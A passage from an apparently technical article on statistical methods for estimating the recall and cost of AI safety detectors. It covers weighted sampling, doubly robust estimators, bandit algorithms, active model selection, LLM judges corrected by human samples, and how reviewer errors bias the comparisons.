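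The scores affect the precision of the estimate but don't bias it. If B gives its misses the same low scores as harmless outputs, stratifying hardly improves precision.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested this method for legal reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They illustrate why with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

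To estimate the filter's recall without labelling every comment, a platform has to estimate how many toxic comments the filter missed. In the simulations, stratified sampling needed as few as half the labels that simple random sampling did. Wei and colleagues recommend using strata of equal size and taking a small pilot sample from each, because the operator doesn't know in advance what share of each stratum is harmful. Using too many strata wastes labels on the pilot samples.

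Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums, with 400 labelled comments for each. Moderators had removed about 10% of the attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by 15% to 42%.

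Harmful outputs of AI models are probably much rarer than rude comments on Reddit, where attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments. Wei and colleagues calculate that simple random sampling takes 9,508 labels to estimate a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value, and 95,941 for a prevalence of 0.1%.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) uses similar weights in a safety test of language models that can operate software tools. A person labelled 83 Portuguese responses from four strata, and the weights scaled these labels to cover 16,822 responses. The estimated harmful share was 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%, compared with an automated judge's 94.8%. The interval is wide because one disagreement between the person and the judge can represent hundreds of responses.

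### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has applied this approach at a much larger scale, every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

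views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety classifiers, and the company adjusts ν and γ to make selection depend more or less on views and risk. The small number ε keeps the chance above zero for items with very low scores. New items without a score get the day's median, so that they aren't left out. The estimate then divides by each item's selection probability *p*:

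prevalence = Σ (views × violation / *p*) / Σ (views / *p*),

where "violation" is 1 or 0 and both sums run over the sample.

Using risk scores as well as views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. For three policies, Pinterest still uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, mostly from a language model that people check. It can then reliably detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

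When Pinterest updates the model behind the risk scores, the expected estimate should stay the same and only the interval should become wider or narrower. The company checks this by comparing estimates based on the old and new scores. Its dashboards also show an *effective sample size*,

(Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*²,

where *a* is an item's views divided by its selection probability. If 90 of 100 sampled items have *a* = 1 and the other 10 have *a* = 10, the effective sample size is only 33. This measure ignores how many violations the sample contains, so a design that finds more of them can have a smaller effective sample and still give a narrower interval.

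A single sample can provide separate estimates by country, content age and part of the app. An AI company could also take one weighted sample of all its outputs, record which detectors flagged each one, and use the same verdicts to estimate every detector's recall. If it kept the outputs, it could later test new detectors on them. User reports can't replace this sampling, because Dobi and colleagues find that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

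Researchers can use the same principle to estimate how often a model produces harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It therefore samples answers from a less safe model and reweights them to match the original model.

### Adding predictions to the weights

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives every unreviewed output a value of 0, even if the operator has a good idea of what a reviewer would say. A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a prediction *m*_i for every output and uses the verdicts to correct it:

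estimated total = Σ *m*_i over all outputs + Σ (*y*_i − *m*_i) / π_i over the reviewed outputs.

The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total prediction error, so the result is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. Suppose the operator is counting harmful outputs and predicts 0.8 for each output of a certain kind, and each has a 10% chance of being reviewed.

| Outcome | Horvitz–Thompson value | Doubly robust value |
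|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reviewed and harmful | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 0.8 + 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.8 |
| Reviewed and harmless | 0 | 0.8 − 0.8 / 0.1 = −7.2 |

If 80% of these outputs really are harmful, the predictions reduce the variance due to random review to a fifth of what it would be without them. If only 10% are harmful, the same predictions make it almost six times as large.

"Doubly robust" can also refer to a property that matters when the operator has to estimate the review probabilities. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain that the bias then depends on the product of the errors in the probabilities and in the predictions, so two small errors cause a much smaller bias. An operator that selects cases at random and records the probabilities doesn't need this protection and uses predictions only to reduce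 noise.

### Limiting extreme weights

Very small review probabilities produce very large weights. In the sample of 500 unflagged outputs, each miss that reviewers find counts 196 times. An operator might limit, or *clip*, the weights, for instance by counting no verdict more than 50 times. Clipping reduces the standard error from about 200 to 50, which makes the estimate look more reliable, but it also lowers the average estimate from 200 misses to 51, so B's recall appears to be 94% instead of 80%.

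Waudby-Smith and colleagues limit the predictions instead of the weights, capping each prediction at *k* × π_i, where the operator chooses *k* in advance. With *k* = 1, the prediction of 0.8 in the table becomes 0.1, and the lowest possible value is −0.9 instead of −7.2. The estimate remains unbiased, but good predictions improve it less.

Another solution is to set a minimum review probability. This also avoids bias, but reviewers have to spend more time on outputs that seem safe.

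### Confidence bounds for an operator that keeps checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If an operator checks the results every day and stops as soon as one detector looks better, the chance of a false conclusion can be much higher than 5%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the operator can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

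One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a claim, such as "at least 1% of unflagged outputs are harmful". The gambler starts with $1. After each output, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (0.01 − verdict / π),

where λ is the size of the bet and the verdict is 1 if a reviewer finds the output harmful, and 0 if the output is harmless or nobody reads it. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. An operator that sees the gambler reach $20 can reject the claim with 95% confidence, whenever that happens.

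With the largest allowed bet and every output reviewed, this takes about 300 harmless outputs in a row. With a 10% review probability, it takes about 3,000 outputs, of which reviewers read about 300. A gambler who bet the maximum would lose everything on one harmful finding, so practical methods use smaller bets.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses such bets to decide how strict a classifier has to be, and names safety classifiers for language models as one application. An operator would start with the strictest threshold, which lets no output through, and relax it as evidence accumulates. Xu and colleagues prove that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the risk never exceeds the operator's limit. The review probabilities can depend on an output's features and on past verdicts, but must stay above a minimum. The proof assumes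 that the traffic doesn't change.

### A UCB loop with weighted rewards

Random review and weighting can be built into a bandit algorithm like this:

1. Put each detector in charge of one batch of randomly assigned traffic.
2. For each detector, add its average weighted reward per output to a bonus for uncertainty. Put the detector with the highest total in charge of the next batch.
3. Give every flag in that batch a review probability above a fixed minimum. Log the probability, the score and the detector's version.
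4. Draw a random number for each flag to decide whether a person reads it, and make sure that reviewers finish all the selected flags.
5. Record 10/π for each confirmed catch, −1/π for each confirmed false alarm and 0 for every other output.
6. Update that detector's average and variance, then return to step 2.

If every flag has a 25% chance of review, a confirmed catch counts as 40 points and a confirmed false alarm as −4. The average daily totals then match the true savings. With A in use, reviewers confirm 150 catches and about 50 false alarms, which gives 5,802 points. With B, they confirm 200 catches and about 248 false alarms, which gives 7,010 points.

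Because these rewards range from −4 to 40 instead of 0 to 1, UCB1's bonus would have to be 44 times as large. At 100,000 outputs a day, detector A would have to be selected for about 65 years before the bonus fell to half the gap between the detectors.

Most outputs earn 0, though, so the rewards vary much less than their range suggests. A bonus based on the observed variance *V* takes advantage of this:

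bonus = √(2*V* ln *t* / *n*) + 3*W* ln *t* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of outputs the detector has handled, *t* is the total for all detectors and *W* is the range, here 44. This bonus falls to half the gap after A has been in charge for about 27 days. The averages would probably be in the right order much sooner, since after four days on each detector B's lead is already about three standard errors. With slightly larger constants, the standard analysis then gives logarithmic regret, as long as the verdicts are correct and the traffic stays the same.

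Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that one can't use data from a UCB algorithm to evaluate a different way of choosing. At each step, UCB picks one arm with certainty, so the others have zero probability. The loop above avoids this by estimating each detector's average only from batches in which that detector was in charge. To learn about B while A is in charge, an operator has to run B silently and give B's flags a chance of review too.

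### What happened when researchers tested this on tax audits

The IRS audits some tax returns, selected by risk, to collect unpaid tax. It also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied whether one algorithm could do both jobs, which they call an *optimise-and-estimate* problem. They also suggest content moderation as a use. An operator with a single team of reviewers has a similar problem, because the team has to both catch harmful outputs and measure how common they are.

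Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, the algorithm received about 500 facts about each of more than 10,000 returns and chose 600 to audit. Results arrived a year late, so the first two years' choices were random. After that, a statistical model predicted how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. They ran every method 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the returns. Because the IRS had already audited all the returns, the researchers could compare each estimate with the true average.

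Their new method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, chooses returns in four steps:

1. Audit the returns with the highest predicted amounts. In the best versions, these took up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
2. Sort the remaining returns into strata with similar predictions.
3. For each of the other 120 audits, pick a stratum at random, with higher chances for riskier strata, and then pick a return at random within it.
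4. Estimate the average for all returns with the Horvitz–Thompson formula. The 480 certain audits have a weight of 1.

If a stratum contains 2,000 returns and has a 50% chance of being picked for each of 120 audits, each of its returns has a 120 × 0.5 / 2,000 = 3% chance of being audited and a weight of 1 / 0.03, or about 33. Setting a minimum probability of picking each stratum keeps the weights from becoming too large.

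In the table, bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average, and revenue is the total over all the years. "Epsilon-greedy" makes 10% of its choices at random and otherwise picks the highest prediction.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
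| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 1 | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 2 | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The confidence intervals for revenue overlap for all methods except the fully random one, so any revenue lost by adding random audits was too small for the experiment to detect. Bias fell from 16.4% to 6.1% when the algorithm made a tenth of its choices at random, and almost disappeared with Adaptive Bin Sampling.

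An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single year. The typical error, which combines bias and variance, was 34% for version 1 of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 21% for the greedy method and 10% for epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate. Averaging over several years reduces the variance but not the bias. If errors were independent from year to year and the biases stayed the same, version 1's average would become more accurate than the greedy method's after four years, and more accurate than epsilon-greedy's after about 25.

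Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased methods unacceptable for many government uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. An operator who needs only a rough estimate, but needs it soon, might reasonably prefer epsilon-greedy. Adaptive Bin Sampling might improve if its estimate reused information from earlier years, as the model-based estimates do. Henderson and colleagues leave this for future work. A doubly robust estimator would be one way to do it.

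Thompson sampling was hard to combine with these weights. In theory it gives every option some chance of being chosen, but when Henderson and colleagues simulated each step 1,000 times in a test on census data, about 75% of the options were never chosen. The estimated probability of choosing those options was therefore zero, which left the Horvitz–Thompson formula undefined because it divides by that probability.

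This study supports mixing prioritised and random review, but it doesn't test the UCB loop because its arms were tax returns rather than detectors.

### Does random review waste reviewers' time?

Reviewers are scarce, and a random case is less likely to be harmful than the next one in the queue, so random review will usually find fewer harmful cases. How many fewer depends on which cases the operator samples from.

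Random sampling from the flags loses fairly few confirmed catches. Suppose reviewers still read the 400 highest-scoring flags each day but choose the last 100 at random from the rest. If harmful outputs are evenly spread within each detector's top 500, reviewers confirm about 45 fewer catches a day when B is running and 30 fewer when A is. After four days on each detector, B's estimated lead is more than three standard errors. The operator loses about 300 confirmed catches over the whole comparison but avoids settling on a detector that is worse by 1,208 points a day.

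If flags block outputs automatically, those 300 harmful outputs never reach anyone, whether or not a person reads them. Random review lets more harm through if only reviewers can stop it, but then the operator can already tell from the highest-scoring flags which detector is better at the current capacity. The operator would need random review only to learn about recall or to plan for a different number of reviewers.

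Randomly reviewing unflagged outputs is much harder to justify as a way of catching harm, since 500 reviews find one harmful output on average, while 500 at the top of B's queue find 400. Random review may still discourage some attackers. Henderson and colleagues make this point about tax, where people may stop complying if they know the authority will never audit them. But with 500 random reviews a day, an unflagged output has only a 0.5% chance of being reviewed.

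Random checks also burden innocent people. More than half of the purely random audits found less than $200, and random review of AI outputs would mean reading many harmless private conversations. An operator that only wants to choose between A and B can avoid this by sampling from the cases they flag.

An operator that has to report recall can spread the review over a long period. Reading 25 random unflagged outputs a day for a year would estimate B's recall to within about 7 percentage points, or about 5 with the two strata described earlier. The estimate would be an average over the year, so it could hide a recent fall in recall.

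## Can reviews be aimed at telling the detectors apart?

A random sample of flags includes many outputs that don't help show which detector is better. If detectors A and B both flag an output, a reviewer's verdict changes both scores by the same amount. An operator that runs its detectors silently on the same traffic can skip such outputs and send reviewers only those on which the detectors disagree.

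### Why agreement cancels

For each output, let *d* be 1 if only B flags it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they agree. With the usual costs of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm,

B's lead over A = Σ *d* × (11 × harm − 1),

where harm is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. When *d* is 0, the truth about the output makes no difference. In the running example:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Effect on B's lead |
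|---|---|---|---|
| Only B flags | 300 | 900 | +2,100 |
| Only A flags | 100 | 108 | −892 |
| Both flag | 500 | 90 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 100 | 97,902 | 0 |

Reviewing all 1,408 disagreements gives B's exact lead of 1,208, which would otherwise take 1,998 reviews. If reviewers have time for only 500 cases, a random sample of the disagreements estimates the lead with a standard error of about 270, compared with about 350 for a random sample of everything either detector flagged. A random sample of 500 cases from all traffic would contain only about seven disagreements.

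The operator still needs to weight the two kinds of disagreement by how often each occurs. If reviewers read 100 outputs of each kind and the operator added up the results unweighted, A would appear to be ahead by about 250 points, because its solo flags are more often correct. But B is better, because it has almost six times as many solo flags.

Reading disagreements also finds less harm than reading the top of the queue. About 142 of 500 random disagreements are harmful, compared with 400 of B's 500 highest-scoring flags. That matters if only a reviewer can stop a harmful output. The workload could also be larger than in this example, since *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that three safety classifiers frequently disagreed about the same request or response.

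### What agreement hides

An operator that reviews only disagreements learns which detector is better but not how good either one is. It doesn't know how many of the 590 shared flags are correct, so B's precision could be anywhere from 17% to 50%. It also never sees the 100 harmful outputs that both detectors miss. If A and B flagged the same outputs, the operator would review nothing, even if both detectors performed badly.

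A third detector that works differently can expose some of these misses. If detector C flags 60 of the 100, those 60 become disagreements and enter the review queue. If the operator scored C only on verdicts collected before C was running, those 60 detections would not count.

Labelling the cases a classifier is least sure about can also preserve a gap in what it has learned. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) compares eight ways of choosing training examples when about 1% of documents belong to the target class. Some experiments started with examples from only one part of that class. Where this initial bias mattered, choosing the least certain documents reinforced it. Discriminative active learning, which looks for documents unlike those already labelled, corrected the bias without significantly reducing overall performance.

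Agreement on flags is also not enough when the order of the scores matters. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared classifiers on nine ordinary datasets, none about AI safety. Labelling every case on which at least two candidates disagreed was enough to identify the most accurate candidate in all 108 comparisons, but in none of them was it enough to identify the best one on a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. For that measure, even someone who knew all the answers in advance would have needed labels for 56–57% of the cases, on average, to prove which candidate was best.

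If reviewers can read only 500 flags and nothing else stops harm, an operator should compare the detectors' top 500 lists. Outputs on both lists count equally for both detectors, so reviewers need to read only the outputs that appear on just one list.

### Model Picker step by step

With many detectors, some disagreements are more informative than others. Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, introduced an algorithm called Model Picker that takes this into account. It handles *K* classifiers and one case at a time:

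1. Give each classifier a weight proportional to exp(−η × its estimated errors so far), where η = √(ln *K* / 2*t*) for case number *t*.
2. Collect every classifier's prediction. For each possible true label, add up the weights of the classifiers that would be wrong. Call this sum *r* and calculate *r*(1 − *r*). Let *v* be the largest result.
3. If *v* is 0, skip the case. Otherwise, request a human label with probability *q*, which is the larger of *v* and η.
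4. If a person labels the case, add 1/*q* to the estimated errors of each classifier that was wrong.

When all the classifiers agree, *r* is either 0 or 1, so *v* is 0 and nobody labels the case. If A and B disagree and have equal weights, *v* is 0.25, so after the first few cases a person labels about a quarter of the disagreements. Once one of them has 95% of the weight, *v* falls to about 0.05. Dividing by *q* in the last step is inverse-probability weighting, which keeps the comparison of errors unbiased even though the algorithm chooses which cases get labeled.

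Karimi and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most 2√(2*T* ln *K*), even if an opponent fixes the stream of cases in advance. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with every label. They tested Model Picker on 102 image classifiers with accuracies between 50% and 82% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In test streams of 10,000 images, Model Picker needed about 1,300 labels (13%) to identify the best classifier with 90% confidence. Competing methods needed up to 2.5 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

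The theorems imply that after ten days of the running example, Model Picker would have requested at most about 2,800 reviews on average, and would have at most a 9% chance of naming the less accurate of A and B. Unfortunately, the more accurate detector is A, so Model Picker would most likely name A.

### Why accuracy is the wrong target

A makes 598 errors a day and B makes 1,190. When they disagree, A is right 1,000 times a day and B 408 times. An algorithm that counts errors therefore favors A more strongly as data accumulates, although B saves 1,208 more points a day.

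Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. To weight them differently in Model Picker, an operator could add 1/*q* to a detector's estimated loss for a miss and 0.1/*q* for a false alarm. The rule for requesting labels can stay the same, because *v* already reflects the worst case, in which the output is harmful. The estimated losses would be unbiased and would favour B in the long run. However, Karimi and colleagues prove their guarantees for errors that count equally, so those guarantees don't automatically carry over.

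Other measures avoid the problem. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) reports the share of positive cases found at a fixed false-positive rate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) adapts its sampling as labels arrive to estimate measures such as precision and recall when positive cases are extremely rare.

### What came after Model Picker

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Model Selector, an algorithm that chooses cases from a fixed pool instead of a stream. At each step, it picks the case whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which classifier is best. It assumes that the best classifier has some error rate ε. Each label then multiplies the odds that a classifier that was right is the best, rather than one that was wrong, by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1. Okanovic and colleagues found that such a large factor can give the first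 few labels too much weight, and that a larger ε often works better. Because Model Selector doesn't choose cases at random, there are no review probabilities that an operator could use to correct the results.

A single detector may not be best everywhere. *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents CAMS, which learns when to use each classifier. An operator might use it to choose one detector for customer conversations and another for coding agents. Like Model Picker, CAMS is more likely to request a label when heavily weighted classifiers disagree, but it measures disagreement with a formula similar to entropy.

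Two more recent methods compare language models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, which picks questions on which the models most likely to be best give dissimilar answers. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends Model Picker to streams of questions with open-ended answers. Such answers have no fixed list of possible labels, so its method, Online LLM Picker, treats each model's answer in turn as if it were correct and calculates how much the other models' scores would vary.

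*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CODA, which first treats the classifiers' combined predictions as provisional labels. It uses these labels to estimate the kinds of mistakes each classifier makes, then updates the estimates with human labels.

| Method | Tested on | Largest reported saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model Picker (Karimi and colleagues) | Images, emotions in text, gas sensors | About 60% |
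| CAMS (Liu and colleagues) | Images, biomedical data and others | More than 90% |
| Model Selector (Okanovic and colleagues) | 16 image and text datasets | 94% |
| CODA (Kay and colleagues) | 26 image and text tasks | More than 70% |
| Select-LLM (Durmazkeser and colleagues) | 23 datasets, including reasoning, translation and summaries | 85% |
| Online LLM Picker (Turrin and colleagues) | Questions, grammar and mathematics | 72% |

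Each saving is relative to that study's own competitors, so the rows don't rank the methods.

Only one of these tests seems to have involved toxic content, and CODA did badly on it. The task was to choose among classifiers for CivilComments, a collection of online comments, a minority of which are toxic. After 100 labels, CODA's cumulative regret was 319, compared with 141 for random sampling and 13 for labelling the comments on which the classifiers disagreed most. CODA's initial estimate of the share of toxic comments was too high.

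But Kay and colleagues measured regret in terms of accuracy. The most accurate classifier labeled 98% of majority-class comments correctly but only 54% of minority-class comments. The test therefore supports reviewing disagreements as an efficient way to find the most accurate classifier, but that classifier would be a poor choice for an operator that mainly wants to catch toxic comments.

### Using a language model as a cheap reviewer

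An operator can also have a language model judge the disagreements and have people check a sample to correct its count. Suppose the model judges all 1,200 outputs that only B flags and labels 330 of them harmful. People then review a random 120 of the 1,200 and find 30 harmful, where the model labeled 33 harmful. The model overcounted by 3 in the sample, which scales to 30 in 1,200, so the corrected estimate is 300.

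This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. If *f* is the judge's verdict and *y* the human one,

estimate = average *f* over all outputs + average (*y* − *f*) over the outputs people read.

This is the doubly robust estimator from the previous section with equal review probabilities, so it is unbiased as long as people read a random sample, however bad the judge is. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the approach to older research on missing data and survey sampling.

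A poor judge can still add noise, so a later version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = average *y* over the outputs people read + λ × (average *f* over all outputs − average *f* over the outputs people read).

If the judge has read far more outputs than people have, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. With *n* human verdicts, the variance is about

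[Var(*y*) − 2λ Cov(*y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)] / *n*.

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / Var(*f*), which reduces it to (1 − ρ²) × Var(*y*) / *n*, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With the judge, *n* human verdicts therefore give the same precision as *n* / (1 − ρ²) without it. If the judge in the example labels 80% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones as harmful, ρ is about 0.68. One hundred human verdicts then give the same precision as about 185 without the judge, or about 150 if λ is not adjusted.

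*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that a judge may be less useful for comparing two versions of an AI agent than for measuring one version's success rate. The two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has little real difference to detect, and its errors on the two transcripts may not cancel. Two detectors that score the same output avoid this problem because a single verdict on that output applies to both.

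### Where to spend the human labels

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study how to divide human labels among tasks when the judge may be good at some kinds of output and bad at others. For each task, let *w* be its importance, *c* the cost of a human label, *n* the number of labels, and *A* the variance that remains after using the judge in the best way. They aim to minimise the sum of *w* × *A* / *n* over all tasks while keeping the total of *c* × *n* within the budget.

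One more label for a task reduces its term by about *wA*/*n*², or *wA*/(*cn*²) per unit of cost. If this number is higher for one task than for another, moving some of the budget to that task reduces the total error. The best division makes the number equal for all tasks, so

*n* is proportional to √(*wA* / *c*).

Suppose *A* is 0.04 for short chats and 0.16 for agent transcripts, and the two are equally important. If they take equally long to read, transcripts should get twice as many labels as chats. If a transcript takes four times as long to read, the two should get the same number.

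The operator doesn't know *A* at first, so Ye and colleagues estimate it with a UCB algorithm, which assigns the next label to the task with the highest plausible value of *wA*/(*cn*²). They prove that the loss from not knowing *A* in advance shrinks as ln *B* / *B*², where *B* is the budget. In a simulation, the algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal division to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. Ye and colleagues mention content moderation as a possible use but didn't test it. Unlike a bandit that chooses detectors, theirs tries to estimate every task well instead of finding the best one.

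*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) comes closer to choosing among detectors. Its proofs contain the same factor of 1 − ρ² for the variance that remains after using machine-generated rewards. With a ρ of 0.68, a UCB bonus based on that variance would be about a quarter smaller. But combining a judge with a bandit requires care, because the bandit's past results affect which outputs people read next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes past results don't affect which outputs are read, although some recent methods allow them to.

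### When the judge has the same blind spots

The judge is likely to share some of the detectors' weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues found that language models' errors are correlated, and the detectors in Karne's tests tended to miss the same indirect requests.

Suppose the judge raises no false alarms but misses most of the requests that A misses. It recognises 90 of the 300 harmful outputs that only B flags, and 90 of the 100 that only A flags. If the operator treats the judge's verdicts as the truth, B's lead becomes

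11 × (90 − 90) − (1,200 − 208) = −992,

and A wins. More verdicts from the same judge don't help. Human verdicts on a random sample of the disagreements do remove the bias, but the judge saves less work. For the outputs that only B flags, 100 human verdicts are now worth about 132.

Harmful outputs that the judge misses distort the estimate more when neither detector flags them. Suppose the judge reads all 98,002 unflagged outputs and recognises only 10 of the 100 harmful ones. People then check a random 500. Their sample has a 63% chance of containing none of the 90 harmful outputs the judge missed. If that happens, people and the judge agree on every output in the sample, so without adjusting λ, the operator estimates 10 shared misses with a standard error of zero. B's recall then appears to be 88% instead of 80%. The estimate is still right on average, because each missed output that people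 find adds 196 to the estimated number of shared misses.

Sending people the outputs the judge is least certain about may make this worse. A judge that confidently misses indirect requests gives outputs involving them a low chance of human review, so the few that people read get very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that extreme sampling probabilities can make uncertainty-based sampling less precise than uniform sampling, and mixes the two methods to prevent this.

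Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, suggest a more general safeguard. They study searches for the best design, such as a new material, in which a model predicts the results of expensive experiments. Under their rule, predictions may decide what to test next, but only real results may count as evidence for the final choice. They prove that the conclusion is then as reliable as promised even if the predictions are terrible, and that bad predictions can only waste experiments. They also construct a case in which counting predictions as real results makes the search always certify the wrong candidate without running any experiments.

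They also prove that if the candidates on a fixed list have nothing in common, predictions can't reduce the number of experiments needed to certify the best one. Predictions might still reduce that number for detectors that run on the same traffic, since one human verdict is evidence about all of them.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies the same separation to choosing between two language models. Predictions determine which prompts people are likely to judge, and two running tests, similar to the gambler's bets in the previous section, add up the evidence for each model from the human verdicts. The chance of stopping and naming the worse model stays below a limit chosen in advance, even if the predictions are poor. An operator could use a similar test to compare two detectors, with a language model deciding which disagreements people should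 read first, as long as every disagreement keeps some chance of review.

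## What if reviewers make mistakes or the traffic changes?

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for reviewers being more likely to read some outputs than others, but not for wrong verdicts. If reviewers would recognise only 150 of 300 harmful outputs, the weighted estimate averages 150, however large the sample. Most of the guarantees described so far also assume that the traffic stays the same.

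### How wrong verdicts change the comparison

Some reviewer mistakes don't change which detector looks better. Suppose reviewers read every flag from detectors A and B in the running example and miss 20% of the harmful outputs each detector flags. They confirm 480 catches for A and 640 for B, which gives savings of 4,482 and 5,250, so B still looks better. If the miss rate is the same for both detectors, it has to exceed 55% before A looks better.

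The order changes sooner if the error rate differs between flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose A is in charge and B runs silently. Reviewers see a warning on outputs that A flagged, but outputs that only B flagged look like ordinary unflagged traffic. Reviewers miss 5% of the harmful outputs with a warning and 50% of those without one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed catches with a warning | 570 of 600 | 475 of 500 |
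| Confirmed catches without a warning | None to confirm | 150 of 300 |
| Flags | 798 | 1,790 |
| Apparent saving | 5,472 | 5,085 |
| True saving | 5,802 | 7,010 |

A appears better by 387, although B is better by 1,208. Reading more cases wouldn't help.

Reviewers who trust flags too much cause the opposite error. If they recognise every harmful output but also confirm 10% of the false alarms, B's lead grows to 2,079 because B raises more false alarms.

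Recall is even more sensitive to reviewer mistakes. B leaves 98,210 outputs unflagged, of which 200 are harmful. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the estimate includes about 490 false misses, and B's estimated recall is 54% instead of 80%.

An operator can measure such errors by slipping cases with known answers into the queue. If reviewers miss a share *m* of harmful outputs and wrongly confirm a share *f* of harmless ones, then

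true number = (number confirmed − *f* × number reviewed) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For the 1,200 outputs that only B flags, this gives 150 / 0.5 = 300, which is correct. The operator needs separate error rates for cases with and without a warning, and the known cases must resemble real ones. For unflagged outputs, the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*: an error of 0.1 percentage points changes the estimated number of misses by about 98, or half the true number.

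### Rare harm, AI suggestions and fatigue

People tend to miss a larger share of harmful cases when they are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Harmful outputs make up 45% of B's flags but only 0.2% of its unflagged outputs, so reviewers could easily be less accurate on the unflagged ones. The experiment didn't test prevalence below 10%, though, and AI transcripts are very different from cell images.

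Majority votes don't necessarily reduce mistakes. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.4, the probability is only 0.35. In the 10% condition, majorities of seven students missed more cancerous cells than individual students did.

Suggestions from an AI system can also influence reviewers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected, so an operator that requires a written reason for dismissing a flag may get more wrong confirmations. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.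 Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without one.

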